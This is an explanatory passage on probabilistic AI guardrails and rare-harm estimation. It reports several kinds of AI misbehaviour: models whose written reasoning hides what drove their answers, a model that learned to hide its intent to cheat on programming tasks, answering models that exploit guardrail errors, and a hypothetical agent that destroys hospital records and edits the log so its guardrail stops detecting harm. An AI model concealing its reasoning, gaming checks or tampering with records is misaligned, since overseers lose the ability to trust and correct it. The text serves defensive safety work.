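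The full design requires training from scratch, but the 2025 proposal also describes a short-term version in which developers fine-tune an existing language model to give short explanations with its risk estimates. They would have to convert the model's sentences into statements that each have a probability of being true, because a language model normally gives the probability of a string of words. For example, "he wants to poison her" can be a less likely string than "he intends to poison her", even though both are true in the same cases.

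### One question, two purposes

A simplified version of the heart-medicine question has two possible explanations. The requester has a hostile purpose with probability 0.01, in which case the probability of harm is 0.2. The purpose is ordinary with probability 0.99, and the probability of harm is then 0.0001, mostly from people who misread the answer. The overall probability of harm is the weighted average, 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0021.

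The user then asks whether the medicine would change the taste of coffee. Suppose 5% of hostile requesters would ask this, but only 0.1% of ordinary ones, since a few novelists and worried relatives might. Hostile requesters are then 50 times as likely to ask, so by Bayes' rule the odds of a hostile purpose rise 50-fold, from 1:99 to about 1:2.

| | Harm probability | Probability before the follow-up | Probability after it |
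|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile purpose | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary purpose | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Average estimate of harm | | 0.0021 | 0.067 |

With a refusal threshold of 1%, the guardrail would allow an answer to the opening question but block an answer to the follow-up. The harm probability for each purpose stayed the same, and the overall estimate changed only because of the evidence about which purpose applies. A guardrail given the follow-up without the opening question would have only a question about the taste of a medicine to assess.

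The two purposes are easy to list, but suppose the guardrail has to sample from a large collection of explanations. Suppose also that the hostile ones have a total probability of 1%. If the guardrail draws twenty explanations in proportion to their probability, the chance that none is hostile is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The estimate is then 0.0001, about 21 times too low. In nearly all the other cases, exactly one of the twenty is hostile and the estimate is about 0.01, roughly five times too high.

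These errors cancel out over many requests, but the guardrail must decide each request separately. With a threshold of 0.1%, it should block the opening question, but it would let an answer through 82% of the time. It would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of including a hostile explanation. If one explanation in a million were hostile, it would need about three million. After the coffee question, twenty samples miss the hostile purpose only about 0.03% of the time. Simple sampling therefore works when the evidence already suggests danger, and fails for requests that are probably harmless but could be disastrous.

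### Searching for the dangerous explanation

The guardrail can find unlikely but dangerous explanations more often by sampling each explanation in proportion to its probability multiplied by the probability of harm under that explanation. The 2024 rule for independent data maximizes the same product. For the opening question, the product is 0.002 for the hostile purpose and 0.000099 for the ordinary one, so the hostile purpose makes up 95% of the samples instead of 1%.

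A plain average over these samples would greatly overstate the risk, so the guardrail has to use importance sampling to correct for how it drew them. A guardrail that looks for a cautious hypothesis, whose forecast bounds the risk under the conditions given earlier, doesn't need this correction, but it must check that the explanation is plausible enough to use.

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to build objects step by step and to produce each one with a probability proportional to a given score. Suppose three explanations have scores of 6, 3 and 1. A network trained to find the highest score could return the top explanation every time, whereas a trained GFlowNet returns the three 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. *Semantic Communication meets System 2 ML* (2025) lists this variety among the reasons for using GFlowNets in reasoning.

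For text, which a network writes one word after another, a common way to train a GFlowNet uses the penalty

(ln Z + ln P − ln R)².

Here R is the explanation's score, P is the probability that the network writes it (the product of the probabilities of its successive words), and Z is a number that the network learns. If the penalty is zero for every explanation, then P = R/Z. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, Z must equal the sum of all the scores, which is 10 in this example. The network learns Z without anyone having to compute that sum. If the network has learned Z correctly but writes the explanation with a score of 1 only 2% of the time instead of 10%, the penalty is (ln 0.2)², or about 2.6, and training raises that explanation's probability.

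The explanations the network finds depend on how they are scored. The 2025 proposal gives higher scores to short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the harm estimate. For example, "The requester wants to poison somebody" reduces it a lot, because the probability of harm is 0.2 if the explanation is true and 0.0001 if it's false, while "The requester owns a cat" doesn't change the estimate.

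In *low-temperature sampling*, the guardrail raises each score to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 concentrates the samples on the highest scores. With the products above and T at 0.5, the hostile share of samples rises from 95% to 99.8%. But if the score is the posterior alone, the same temperature reduces the hostile share from 1% to about 0.01%. Low temperatures therefore help find a cautious hypothesis only if the score includes harm. Bengio and colleagues also suggest annealing, which starts at a high temperature to search widely and then gradually lowers it.

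*Markov chain Monte Carlo* is an older method that starts from one explanation and repeatedly proposes a small change. The usual version accepts every change that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. Over a long enough run, it visits explanations in proportion to their scores. But good explanations may be far apart. To get from "she is writing a crime novel" to "she wants to kill her husband" by small edits, the search may have to pass through a muddled explanation with a thousandth of the score, and it will accept that step only once in a thousand attempts. The 2025 proposal therefore recommends trained networks, which can jump straight to a distant explanation. A network can also propose starting points for a Monte Carlo search to improve.

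None of these methods guarantees that the guardrail finds every important explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Somebody who has visited many mountains can guess where others might be, but can't rule out another one without visiting every spot. Bengio and colleagues suggest supplying the system with all existing scientific theories, so that it at least doesn't miss an idea people have already had. A guardrail's developers could likewise supply it with known kinds of misuse, though recognizing a new kind of attack would still depend on the explanations the network generates.

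### How finely to divide the explanations

Partial explanations cause a problem for the risk bound that is separate from the search. If the plausibility cut α is 0.005, the hostile purpose, at 0.01, passes it and the bound is 20%.

Suppose the Explainer divides the hostile purpose into ten more specific and equally likely explanations, such as "she wants to poison her husband for his money" and "he wants to poison a colleague out of jealousy". Each has a posterior of 0.001, so all ten fall below the cutoff. Only the ordinary purpose remains, and the bound falls to 0.01%. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the answer before the division and allows it afterwards, even though the evidence is the same.

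More detailed explanations can also raise the bound. Suppose a tenth of hostile requesters already have the medicine and a victim in the next room, and the probability of harm from them is 0.9. Giving them a separate explanation raises the bound to 0.9 if α is low enough to keep an explanation with a posterior probability of 0.001.

The 2024 theorems deal with this by requiring a lower α when a finer list of hypotheses reduces the prior of the true one. But this assumes the list is fixed in advance, while an Explainer generates a new list for each request. Developers could group similar explanations before applying the cut, but they would need a rule for what counts as similar. Bengio and colleagues leave deriving bounds from partial explanations to future work, which will have to settle this question. Splitting an explanation doesn't affect the average estimate, because ten explanations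 with a tenth of the weight each together contribute as much as the original.

### What researchers have tried so far

The 2024 experiment with the exploding machine tested the cautious rule but not the search for explanations, because each hypothesis was a string of ten zeros and ones and the program could calculate the posterior of all 1,024 exactly. The paper says that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. One reason is that whether an explanation is included depends on how its weight compares with the total weight of all those ranked above it, and a sampler can easily miss some of that weight.

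GFlowNets have handled larger problems, including the causal diagrams mentioned earlier. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried such methods only on theories within a single domain, with descriptions short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to write. No one had yet shown whether the methods would work at a larger scale.

The closest precedent for the Explainer is *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2024). Hu, Jain and colleagues treated a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as a latent variable. They fine-tuned the model with a GFlowNet objective to sample chains of thought roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. They used small tasks, such as adding and subtracting a few whole numbers.

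Later researchers have extended the approach to mathematical problems with several correct solutions and to models that process images, and *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) cites examples of both. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses it to sample reasoning about pictures. That paper also identifies two obstacles and proposes remedies for them. The standard objective needs a score after every token (a word or piece of a word), which is infeasible for a chain of thousands of tokens, and exploring a large space of possible chains efficiently is still difficult.

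A guardrail's task is easier in that its explanations could be much shorter than a chain of thousands of tokens. But it is also harder, because researchers can't check a stranger's intentions the way they can usually check the answer to a mathematical problem. These experiments also rewarded explanations that lead to a good answer, whereas a guardrail has to find the improbable explanation that leads to harm. A network's success at finding several correct solutions is only indirect evidence that it could find that explanation.

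### Does the explanation drive the estimate?

Suppose the system returns a risk of 0.01% with the explanation that the requester is probably a student. The explanation is useful to an auditor only if the estimate depends on it. Otherwise the network might have reached the estimate in some other way, and the auditor would be checking an explanation that had no effect on the estimate.

Language models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ.

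Penalizing bad reasoning can also backfire. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalized for writing about cheating on programming tasks learned to hide its intention and often kept cheating.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their design makes explanations harder to fake. Their averaged estimate is calculated from the probabilities of the statements in the explanations, whereas an ordinary language model writes reasoning and then an answer, with no formula connecting them. Their training also penalizes contradictions. In the copying-tool example, a forecaster that assigns a probability of 0.34 to a hostile purpose, and 0.2 to harm given that purpose, is penalized if it also puts the overall risk at 0.0001. Training can detect this mismatch without knowing the requester's real purpose. They conclude that a chain of statements can't be plausible at every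 step and still lead to a harmful conclusion without incurring a penalty.

The argument applies only to the averaged estimate. The 2026 paper uses the same symbol for direct and averaged predictions, and allows either. If a guardrail estimates the risk directly and produces an explanation afterwards, the calculation doesn't connect the two. Developers who want explanations that auditors can rely on should therefore require the averaged estimate for serious requests, even though it takes more computation.

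Even then, a wrong explanation can be consistent, as in the earlier patch example. If the forecaster gives the hostile purpose a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.34 after the coffee question, the average is 0.0002 and the numbers are still consistent. Correcting the error requires good estimates of how common poisoners are and how often they ask such questions.

The Explainer could also leave out the hostile purpose and propose only "the requester is a student". The forecaster might give this a probability of 0.6, with a harm probability of 0.0001 whether it's true or false. The average is then 0.0001, again without any contradiction. But both harm probabilities are direct estimates, and they are too low because they leave out the poisoners among students and non-students. To expose this error, training would have to include questions about hostile purposes in similar cases.

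Every explanation eventually ends in a direct estimate of this kind. According to the 2025 proposal, these estimates will often be impossible to interpret fully, like a physicist's quick sense of how water will flow, which she may be unable to put into words. Under the proposal, users would be able to ask for more detail about any part of an explanation. The 2026 paper adds that it only partly solves the problem of knowledge the model doesn't put into words.

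Researchers could test a trained Explainer with a version of the hint experiment. They would add a detail that makes a hostile purpose more likely, such as the question about coffee, and compare the change in the risk estimate with the change that the stated probabilities imply. They could also tell the forecaster to assume that a stated purpose is false, and check that its estimate moves to the value it had given for that case. A mismatch would show that something outside the explanation affects the estimate. Passing would be weaker evidence, because an explanation that leaves out the hostile purpose could still pass the check on the statements it includes.

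## Why rare worst cases are hard to bound

If hostile explanations for a request have a combined probability of 1%, a guardrail that samples explanations in proportion to their probability must draw 299 to have a 95% chance of including a hostile one. The same arithmetic limits what people can learn about a rare harm by waiting to see whether it happens.

Suppose each trial causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n harmless trials, a hospital can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value it can't reject satisfies

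(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hospital that has installed 1,000 patches without losing any records can put the risk per patch below 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million harmless patches, or more than a thousand years at 50 a week. If one patch causes harm, the hospital needs about 4.7 million patches in total.

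The trials must also match the conditions of use. Three million test runs on half-empty disks give no information about full ones. A chatbot company can collect three million requests in a few hours, but to apply the rule, it must know that every one of them ended harmlessly, and it rarely does.

### What training can learn from rare harms

A network that learns from outcomes is short of evidence in the same way. Suppose harm follows one request in 10,000 of a certain kind, but the network's estimate is one in a million. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the network's average log loss exceeds that of a perfect forecaster by

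p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first term is 0.0001 × ln 100, or about 0.00046. The second is about −0.00010, because the network scores slightly better than a perfect forecaster whenever no harm occurs. Their sum is about 0.00036 nats per query (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A network that estimates 25% when the truth is 20% has an extra loss of about 0.0070. Correcting that error would hardly ever change a guardrail's decision, yet it reduces the loss about 19 times as much as correcting a hundredfold underestimate of a rare danger.

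The correction is also irregular. If training processes 1,000 of these queries at a time, about 90% of the batches contain no harm and push the estimate further down, and only the remaining batches push it back up. For a true risk of one in a million and an estimate of one in a hundred million, the extra loss is another hundred times smaller. Developers can give harm questions more weight in training, as the 2026 design requires, but that doesn't add examples of harm.

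### Small risks and many requests

If the probability of harm is at most one in a million for each of a billion requests, the expected number of harms can still be as high as 1,000, whether or not the requests are independent. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

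To show that a service handling 2.5 billion messages a day causes less than one expected harm a day, its developer would have to show that the risk per message is below 0.4 in a billion. By the rule of three, doing so with 95% confidence would require checking the consequences of 7.5 billion messages, or three days of traffic, and finding no harm.

Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation, and have made the most progress on rare outputs, such as a model giving working instructions for a poison, rather than rare outcomes in the world, such as a death from that poison. Developers can ask a model the same question a million times and have another model judge the answers, but they can't repeat real-world events to count how often someone dies. Methods for rare outputs can still help test a guardrail model, for example by estimating how often it would approve an answer that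 a slower, more careful judge would reject.

### Making rare answers common

Importance sampling works for a model's answers much as it does for explanations. A researcher samples from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often than the original. Each harmful answer y then counts with a weight of p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless answers count as zero. The average is

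Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y) = Σ p(y) × h(y),

where h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Since q cancels, the result is the original model's probability of a harmful answer.

Suppose that probability is one in 10,000, and the proposal gives harmful answers half the time. In the ideal case, every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About half of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful, so the average is about 0.0001, with a typical error of 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million answers to be as precise.

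Real proposals do less well because the weights vary from answer to answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built proposals by altering a model's internal activity to make it less safe, then tuned them to stay close to the original model. They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests and checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

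Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 ordinary samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Testing each request once would therefore miss nearly all of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

Rewording a request could also greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of another.

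The method has two weaknesses that matter for very small risks. First, it estimates how often a judge model calls an answer harmful, so a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 adds about 0.0001 to the estimate, however many samples the researcher takes. Second, the proposal can miss some kinds of harmful answer. If half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the proposal almost never gives, a typical run contains none of them, and the estimate is about half the true value with nothing in the sample to show that it is too low.

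Liu and colleagues avoid the second problem by sampling only from the original model. Their method, *weighted ensemble sampling*, starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to decide which to continue. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and one looks worrying. The method replaces it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002, and reduces the other 99 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0198, so the total weight is still 1. If five of the 50 copies end harmfully and none of the other answers do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0002, or 0.1%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however badly the method chooses which answers to copy, although bad choices make it noisier.

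The estimates can be quite noisy. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 12 times in a million. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, one version's estimates averaged almost exactly the right value, but their standard deviation between runs was about 21 in a million, which is larger than the rate itself. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of about 29 in a million. The two proposal-based methods in the comparison, including Angell and colleagues', had even larger standard deviations of 43 and 37 in a million. The reference rate of 12 in a million is itself based on only about 13 toxic stories among a million samples.

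Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as harmful, which made harmful stories nearly seven times as common, and reused the old samples. The proposal-based estimates were about 60% too low because their proposals targeted the old kind of harm. Most versions of weighted ensemble sampling were within about 2%. This is useful for a guardrail because people may well revise the wording of H after seeing what the first version missed.

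*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds tools for studying how often rare answers occur and what they have in common, which could help developers prevent them.

### When nobody can find an example

All these methods need to find some harmful answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether one can estimate a probability without finding a single case. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code scrambled so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. The probability of a particular code is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

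"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests ways to estimate how often a model's next token will be one particular token, when the input is random and the model always picks its most likely token. The experiments used three tiny language models and eight simple ways of generating random text. The true probabilities, measured from about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

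Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score, treating each position separately. The other changed the text one token at a time in a Markov chain, so it could find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

Wu and Hilton's alternative, *activation extrapolation*, uses the numbers inside the network just before it outputs a token. It splits each run's numbers into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It treats the two parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of those cases that would produce the target token.

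Importance sampling beat activation extrapolation on average, and both beat ordinary sampling. Each estimate was scored with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which gave the methods help they would not have in real use.

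Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They repeated the tests with penalties that stay finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation never did, but its estimates were too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

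They also tried *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has been reached. The program starts with many sets of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. Multiplying the shares that pass each stage gives the estimate.

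This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. Underestimates are more dangerous for a guardrail, so activation extrapolation may be the better choice for catastrophic harms, even though it is usually less accurate. For everyday requests, its overestimates would cause unnecessary refusals.

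Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. Multilevel splitting relies on a mathematical model of the network's internal activity, and may count patterns of activity that no actual text could produce. Even the reference values are imprecise for events with a probability of one in a billion, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases. Nobody has tested whether the results for these tiny models also hold for a large model writing whole answers.

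### Forecasting from the worst requests in a sample

A developer can't tell from an estimate for one request how bad the worst request will be after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this from the riskiest requests in a small test.

Jones and colleagues first estimate, for every test request, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They therefore fit a straight line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

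Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 requests and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000. The last figure is about one in 2,400, even though no request in the test had a probability above one in a million.

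Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, and so would have given false reassurance, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

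Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. A real answer can convey the same information in many other sentences. The forecasts were also good in a smaller test that used repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence's probability with their importance-sampling estimates, and successfully used 2,300 paraphrases to forecast the worst case among 5,400 others. That test was fairly easy because they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups.

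Both forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That assumption fails if users adapt to what the model refuses. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but going from 1,000 test requests to a day of ChatGPT traffic requires extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million. Ten extreme points from a small sample are weak evidence that the trend continues that far, especially if a few very unusual requests behave differently from the rest.

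### What an average guarantee covers

Conformal risk control makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, and works even if the guardrail's estimates are badly calibrated. Suppose a hospital has records of n past patches, with the guardrail's estimate and the actual outcome for each. For any refusal threshold θ, let k(θ) be the number of patches that the guardrail would have released and that caused harm. The hospital picks the highest θ for which

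(k(θ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the risk it will accept. The probability that the guardrail releases the next patch and the patch causes harm is then at most ε.

The proof treats the next patch as one more record. If the hospital knew all n + 1 outcomes, it could choose the highest threshold at which harmful releases make up at most a share ε of all the patches. If the order of the patches carries no information, the next patch is as likely as any other to be one of those harmful releases, so the chance that it is one is at most ε. The hospital doesn't know the next patch's outcome, so the formula adds 1 to the count of harmful releases, as if the next patch were one. This can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold never releases more patches, so the bound still holds.

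With 9,999 records and a limit of 0.1%, the hospital can choose a threshold that would have let through up to nine harmful patches. For a limit of one in a million, it needs at least 999,999 records, even if no patch ever caused harm. The rule of three requires three times as many because it gives a bound with 95% confidence, while conformal risk control limits an average risk.

The guarantee averages over patches and over the records that the hospital might have collected, so it doesn't apply to any particular patch. Suppose 1% of patches change the database, the guardrail releases all of these, and 10% of them destroy records, while other patches are harmless. The overall risk is 0.1%, so the guarantee holds, but an engineer who is about to install a database patch faces a risk of 10%.

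The hospital could choose a separate threshold for database patches, but it would have only about 100 records of them, and the lowest limit the method can guarantee with that many is about 1%. More specific groups have fewer records, and a single unusual request has none of its own. The method also assumes that the order of the requests carries no information, so the guarantee can fail when a new kind of request appears. For these reasons, the method is useful for checking a guardrail's everyday performance but provides little support for claims about catastrophes.

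### Harms without precedent

Counting past events gives almost no information about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If a type of AI service has run for three years without causing a mass poisoning, the exact version of the rule of three puts the yearly risk below 63%. Nobody believes the risk is close to that high, but that belief rests on knowledge about poisons, people and hospitals rather than on the three-year record.

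Hypotheses let a guardrail use such knowledge. Suppose a hospital would lose all its records during a move to a new server only if the disk was full, the copying tool overwrote files, and the backup failed. According to its logs, the disk was full in 1% of moves. In tests on a spare machine, the tool overwrote files 60% of the time when the disk was full, and in practice drills, 2% of backups failed. If these figures can be multiplied, the risk is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.012%. The hospital can estimate each figure from a few hundred trials without losing its records. Establishing a bound that low by the rule of three would take 25,000 harmless moves.

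This resembles multilevel splitting, with stages in the world instead of inside a network. But multilevel splitting measures each stage in cases that have passed the previous one, whereas the hospital measured its backups on ordinary days. If the backups are on the same disk as the records, a full disk may stop them from working, and the risk is then 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%, which is 50 times higher. The failure rates alone don't show this connection, but a hypothesis about where the backups are stored can include it, and the hospital can easily check the location.

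Bengio and colleagues contrast their 2024 approach with methods that learn by exploring, because exploration may itself cause harm. Their bounds do require the correct hypothesis to be on the list, though, and for very small risks this requirement is severe. The total risk satisfies

P(H) ≤ P(H if the list is complete) + P(the list is incomplete).

If the hospital thinks there's a one-in-a-thousand chance that its list lacks the mechanism that matters, it can't get a bound below one in a thousand from this formula, even if every hypothesis on the list puts the risk at zero. A bound of one in a million would require more than 99.9999% confidence that nothing important is missing.

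Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often new causes of harm will appear, using the share of past cases whose cause appears only once. If 50 of 1,000 accident reports each describe a cause that no other report mentions, about 5% of future accidents should have a cause that isn't in the reports. This works only if future accidents come from the same conditions as past ones, so it is least reliable for a new technology, where people most want to know what they have overlooked.

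A guardrail can't account for harms its other hypotheses miss by adding a hypothesis that "something else" will go wrong. If this hypothesis has a weight of 0.1% and predicts that harm is certain, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the average estimate for every patch, because it doesn't describe anything that would make one patch more dangerous than another. A threshold of 0.05% on that estimate would then block every patch. If the guardrail instead compares releasing a patch with abstaining, and "something else" is equally likely either way, the hypothesis gives it no reason to block any particular patch.

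## How the guardrail model itself can fail or be misled

A guardrail model can be right on average and still badly underestimate the risk of the requests it lets through, because a request is more likely to pass if the model underestimates its risk. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of the hospital's patch, all equally risky, and the guardrail scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one nat in log-odds. A typical error then changes the estimated odds of harm by a factor of about 2.7. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, and e²·⁵ is about 12, so the estimated odds of harm for the safest-looking patch are about one-twelfth of the true odds.

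### Searching for what passes

If each patch really has a 5% risk and θ is 1%, a single patch gets through about 5% of the time. With 100 patches to choose from, at least one gets through more than 99% of the time, even though the guardrail's accuracy hasn't changed.

The factor grows much faster with the size of the errors than with the number of candidates. With a million candidates, it rises from 12 to about 130. With errors twice as large, it rises to about 150 for just 100 candidates. Real networks may be even more vulnerable, because they sometimes make gross errors that would almost never occur under a normal distribution. If the guardrail is completely wrong about one patch in 10,000, a search through 10,000 patches has a 63% chance of finding at least one such error.

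Picking the patch with the lowest estimate still helps when the candidates really differ. If their true log-odds also vary with a standard deviation of one nat, the safest-looking of 100 patches appears about 35 times safer than a typical one but is actually about 6 times safer. The agent should prefer that patch, but nobody should treat its score as an accurate estimate of its risk.

People who reword a question after a refusal, often innocently, are searching for a version that the guardrail will allow. Training an answering model can amount to the same search on a much larger scale. If the model is rewarded only for actions that the guardrail allows, it tries a huge number of actions during training, and those that pass are reinforced, including any that pass by mistake. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed searching for a cautious hypothesis, which is harder to exploit than averaging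 over hypotheses. However, a network would have to carry out that search, and the answering model could learn to exploit the network's errors.

Developers can correct for selection if they know how many candidates somebody tried. For 100 equally risky patches, adding 2.5 nats to the chosen patch's score cancels the effect on average. They can also choose a patch with one estimator and check it with another. If the two make independent errors, the second estimate avoids the selection effect, because nobody chose the patch for scoring well on it. But networks trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate is still about 3.5 times too low.

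People trying to get a harmful answer past the guardrail can exploit errors that random testing would rarely reveal. Bengio and colleagues expect the 2026 design to resist some of these attempts because it treats untrusted text as something somebody wrote, not as an instruction to follow or a fact to accept. They add that this wouldn't stop an attacker who systematically corrupts the training data or the software that sorts text into facts and claims. They haven't tested how much protection the design gives.

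### When the record of harm is wrong

A guardrail can also miss harm because it has learned to predict whether harm was recorded rather than whether it occurred. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data as long as the record is correct. If their weights start at 2% for "harm occurred" and 98% for "harm was recorded", they stay there until the record is wrong.

Now suppose the hospital's agent proposes an action that would let it edit the log. The first hypothesis, "harm occurred", counts tampering as harm and puts the risk at 90%. The second puts it at 0.1%, because an edited log will show nothing wrong. The weighted average is 1.9%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% would allow the action. With a plausibility cut of 1%, though, the first hypothesis stays in the plausible set, so the risk bound is 90% and the guardrail blocks the action, even though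 the data can't settle which hypothesis is right.

A single failure may remove this protection. Suppose the agent gets access anyway, destroys some records and leaves a clean entry in the log. The probability of a clean entry was 0.1% under "harm occurred" and 90% under "harm was recorded". The weight of "harm occurred" relative to "harm was recorded" therefore falls by a factor of 900, to about 0.002% of the total. That is far below the cut, so the guardrail now predicts recorded harm rather than actual harm. The theorem can't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the hypothesis that generates the data stays in the plausible set, and that hypothesis is "harm was recorded" when the data come from the log.

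Even without tampering, a software bug that drops a single report of harm may lead the guardrail to discard the right hypothesis. It helps to include hypotheses in which harm occurs but the log sometimes misses it, because a missing report counts much less against them. The 2026 design can do this by treating a log entry as a claim by the logging software. Independent evidence also helps. If nurses phone to say that they can't open any records, an edited log is no longer the only evidence, and an agent would have to interfere with the phone calls as well.

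### The 2026 safety argument

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Bengio described his approach as baking honesty into AI to get safety. But a network that only approximates an honest forecaster will make errors, and in some networks those errors might add up to a catastrophe. The 2026 paper tries to show that training is very unlikely to produce one of those networks.

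Bengio and colleagues call a forecaster dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H over the whole run by more than a set limit, compared with always abstaining. Both probabilities come from the ideal posterior. For example, if the limit is 0.7 and H has a probability of 0.1% when the system always abstains, a forecaster that raises the probability above about 0.2% is dangerous. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers both a forecaster that hides a goal and one that is wrong by bad luck.

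The argument applies to harms that require many wrong approvals or a few very large errors. A forecaster lets such a harm through only if it repeatedly underestimates the risk, in a pattern that allows the harmful course of events to continue.

The next step groups forecasters into narrow bands by their value of J, the objective that measures total training error. Before training, the network's starting values are random, so each band contains some share of dangerous forecasters. R_shell is the largest such share in any band. Training then changes how likely each forecaster is, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it raises the dangerous share within a band. The theorem states that, at any given step of training,

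probability of a dangerous forecaster ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

These invented numbers show how it works:

| Training error J | Probability that training ends here | Dangerous share at the start, per million | Factor from training | Dangerous share after training, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 30% | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 60% | 4 | 10 | 40 |

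The overall probability of a dangerous forecaster is the weighted average of the last column, or 56 in a million. R_shell is 4 in a million and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 200 in a million. It is higher than the true figure because it combines the worst share with the worst factor, which come from different bands.

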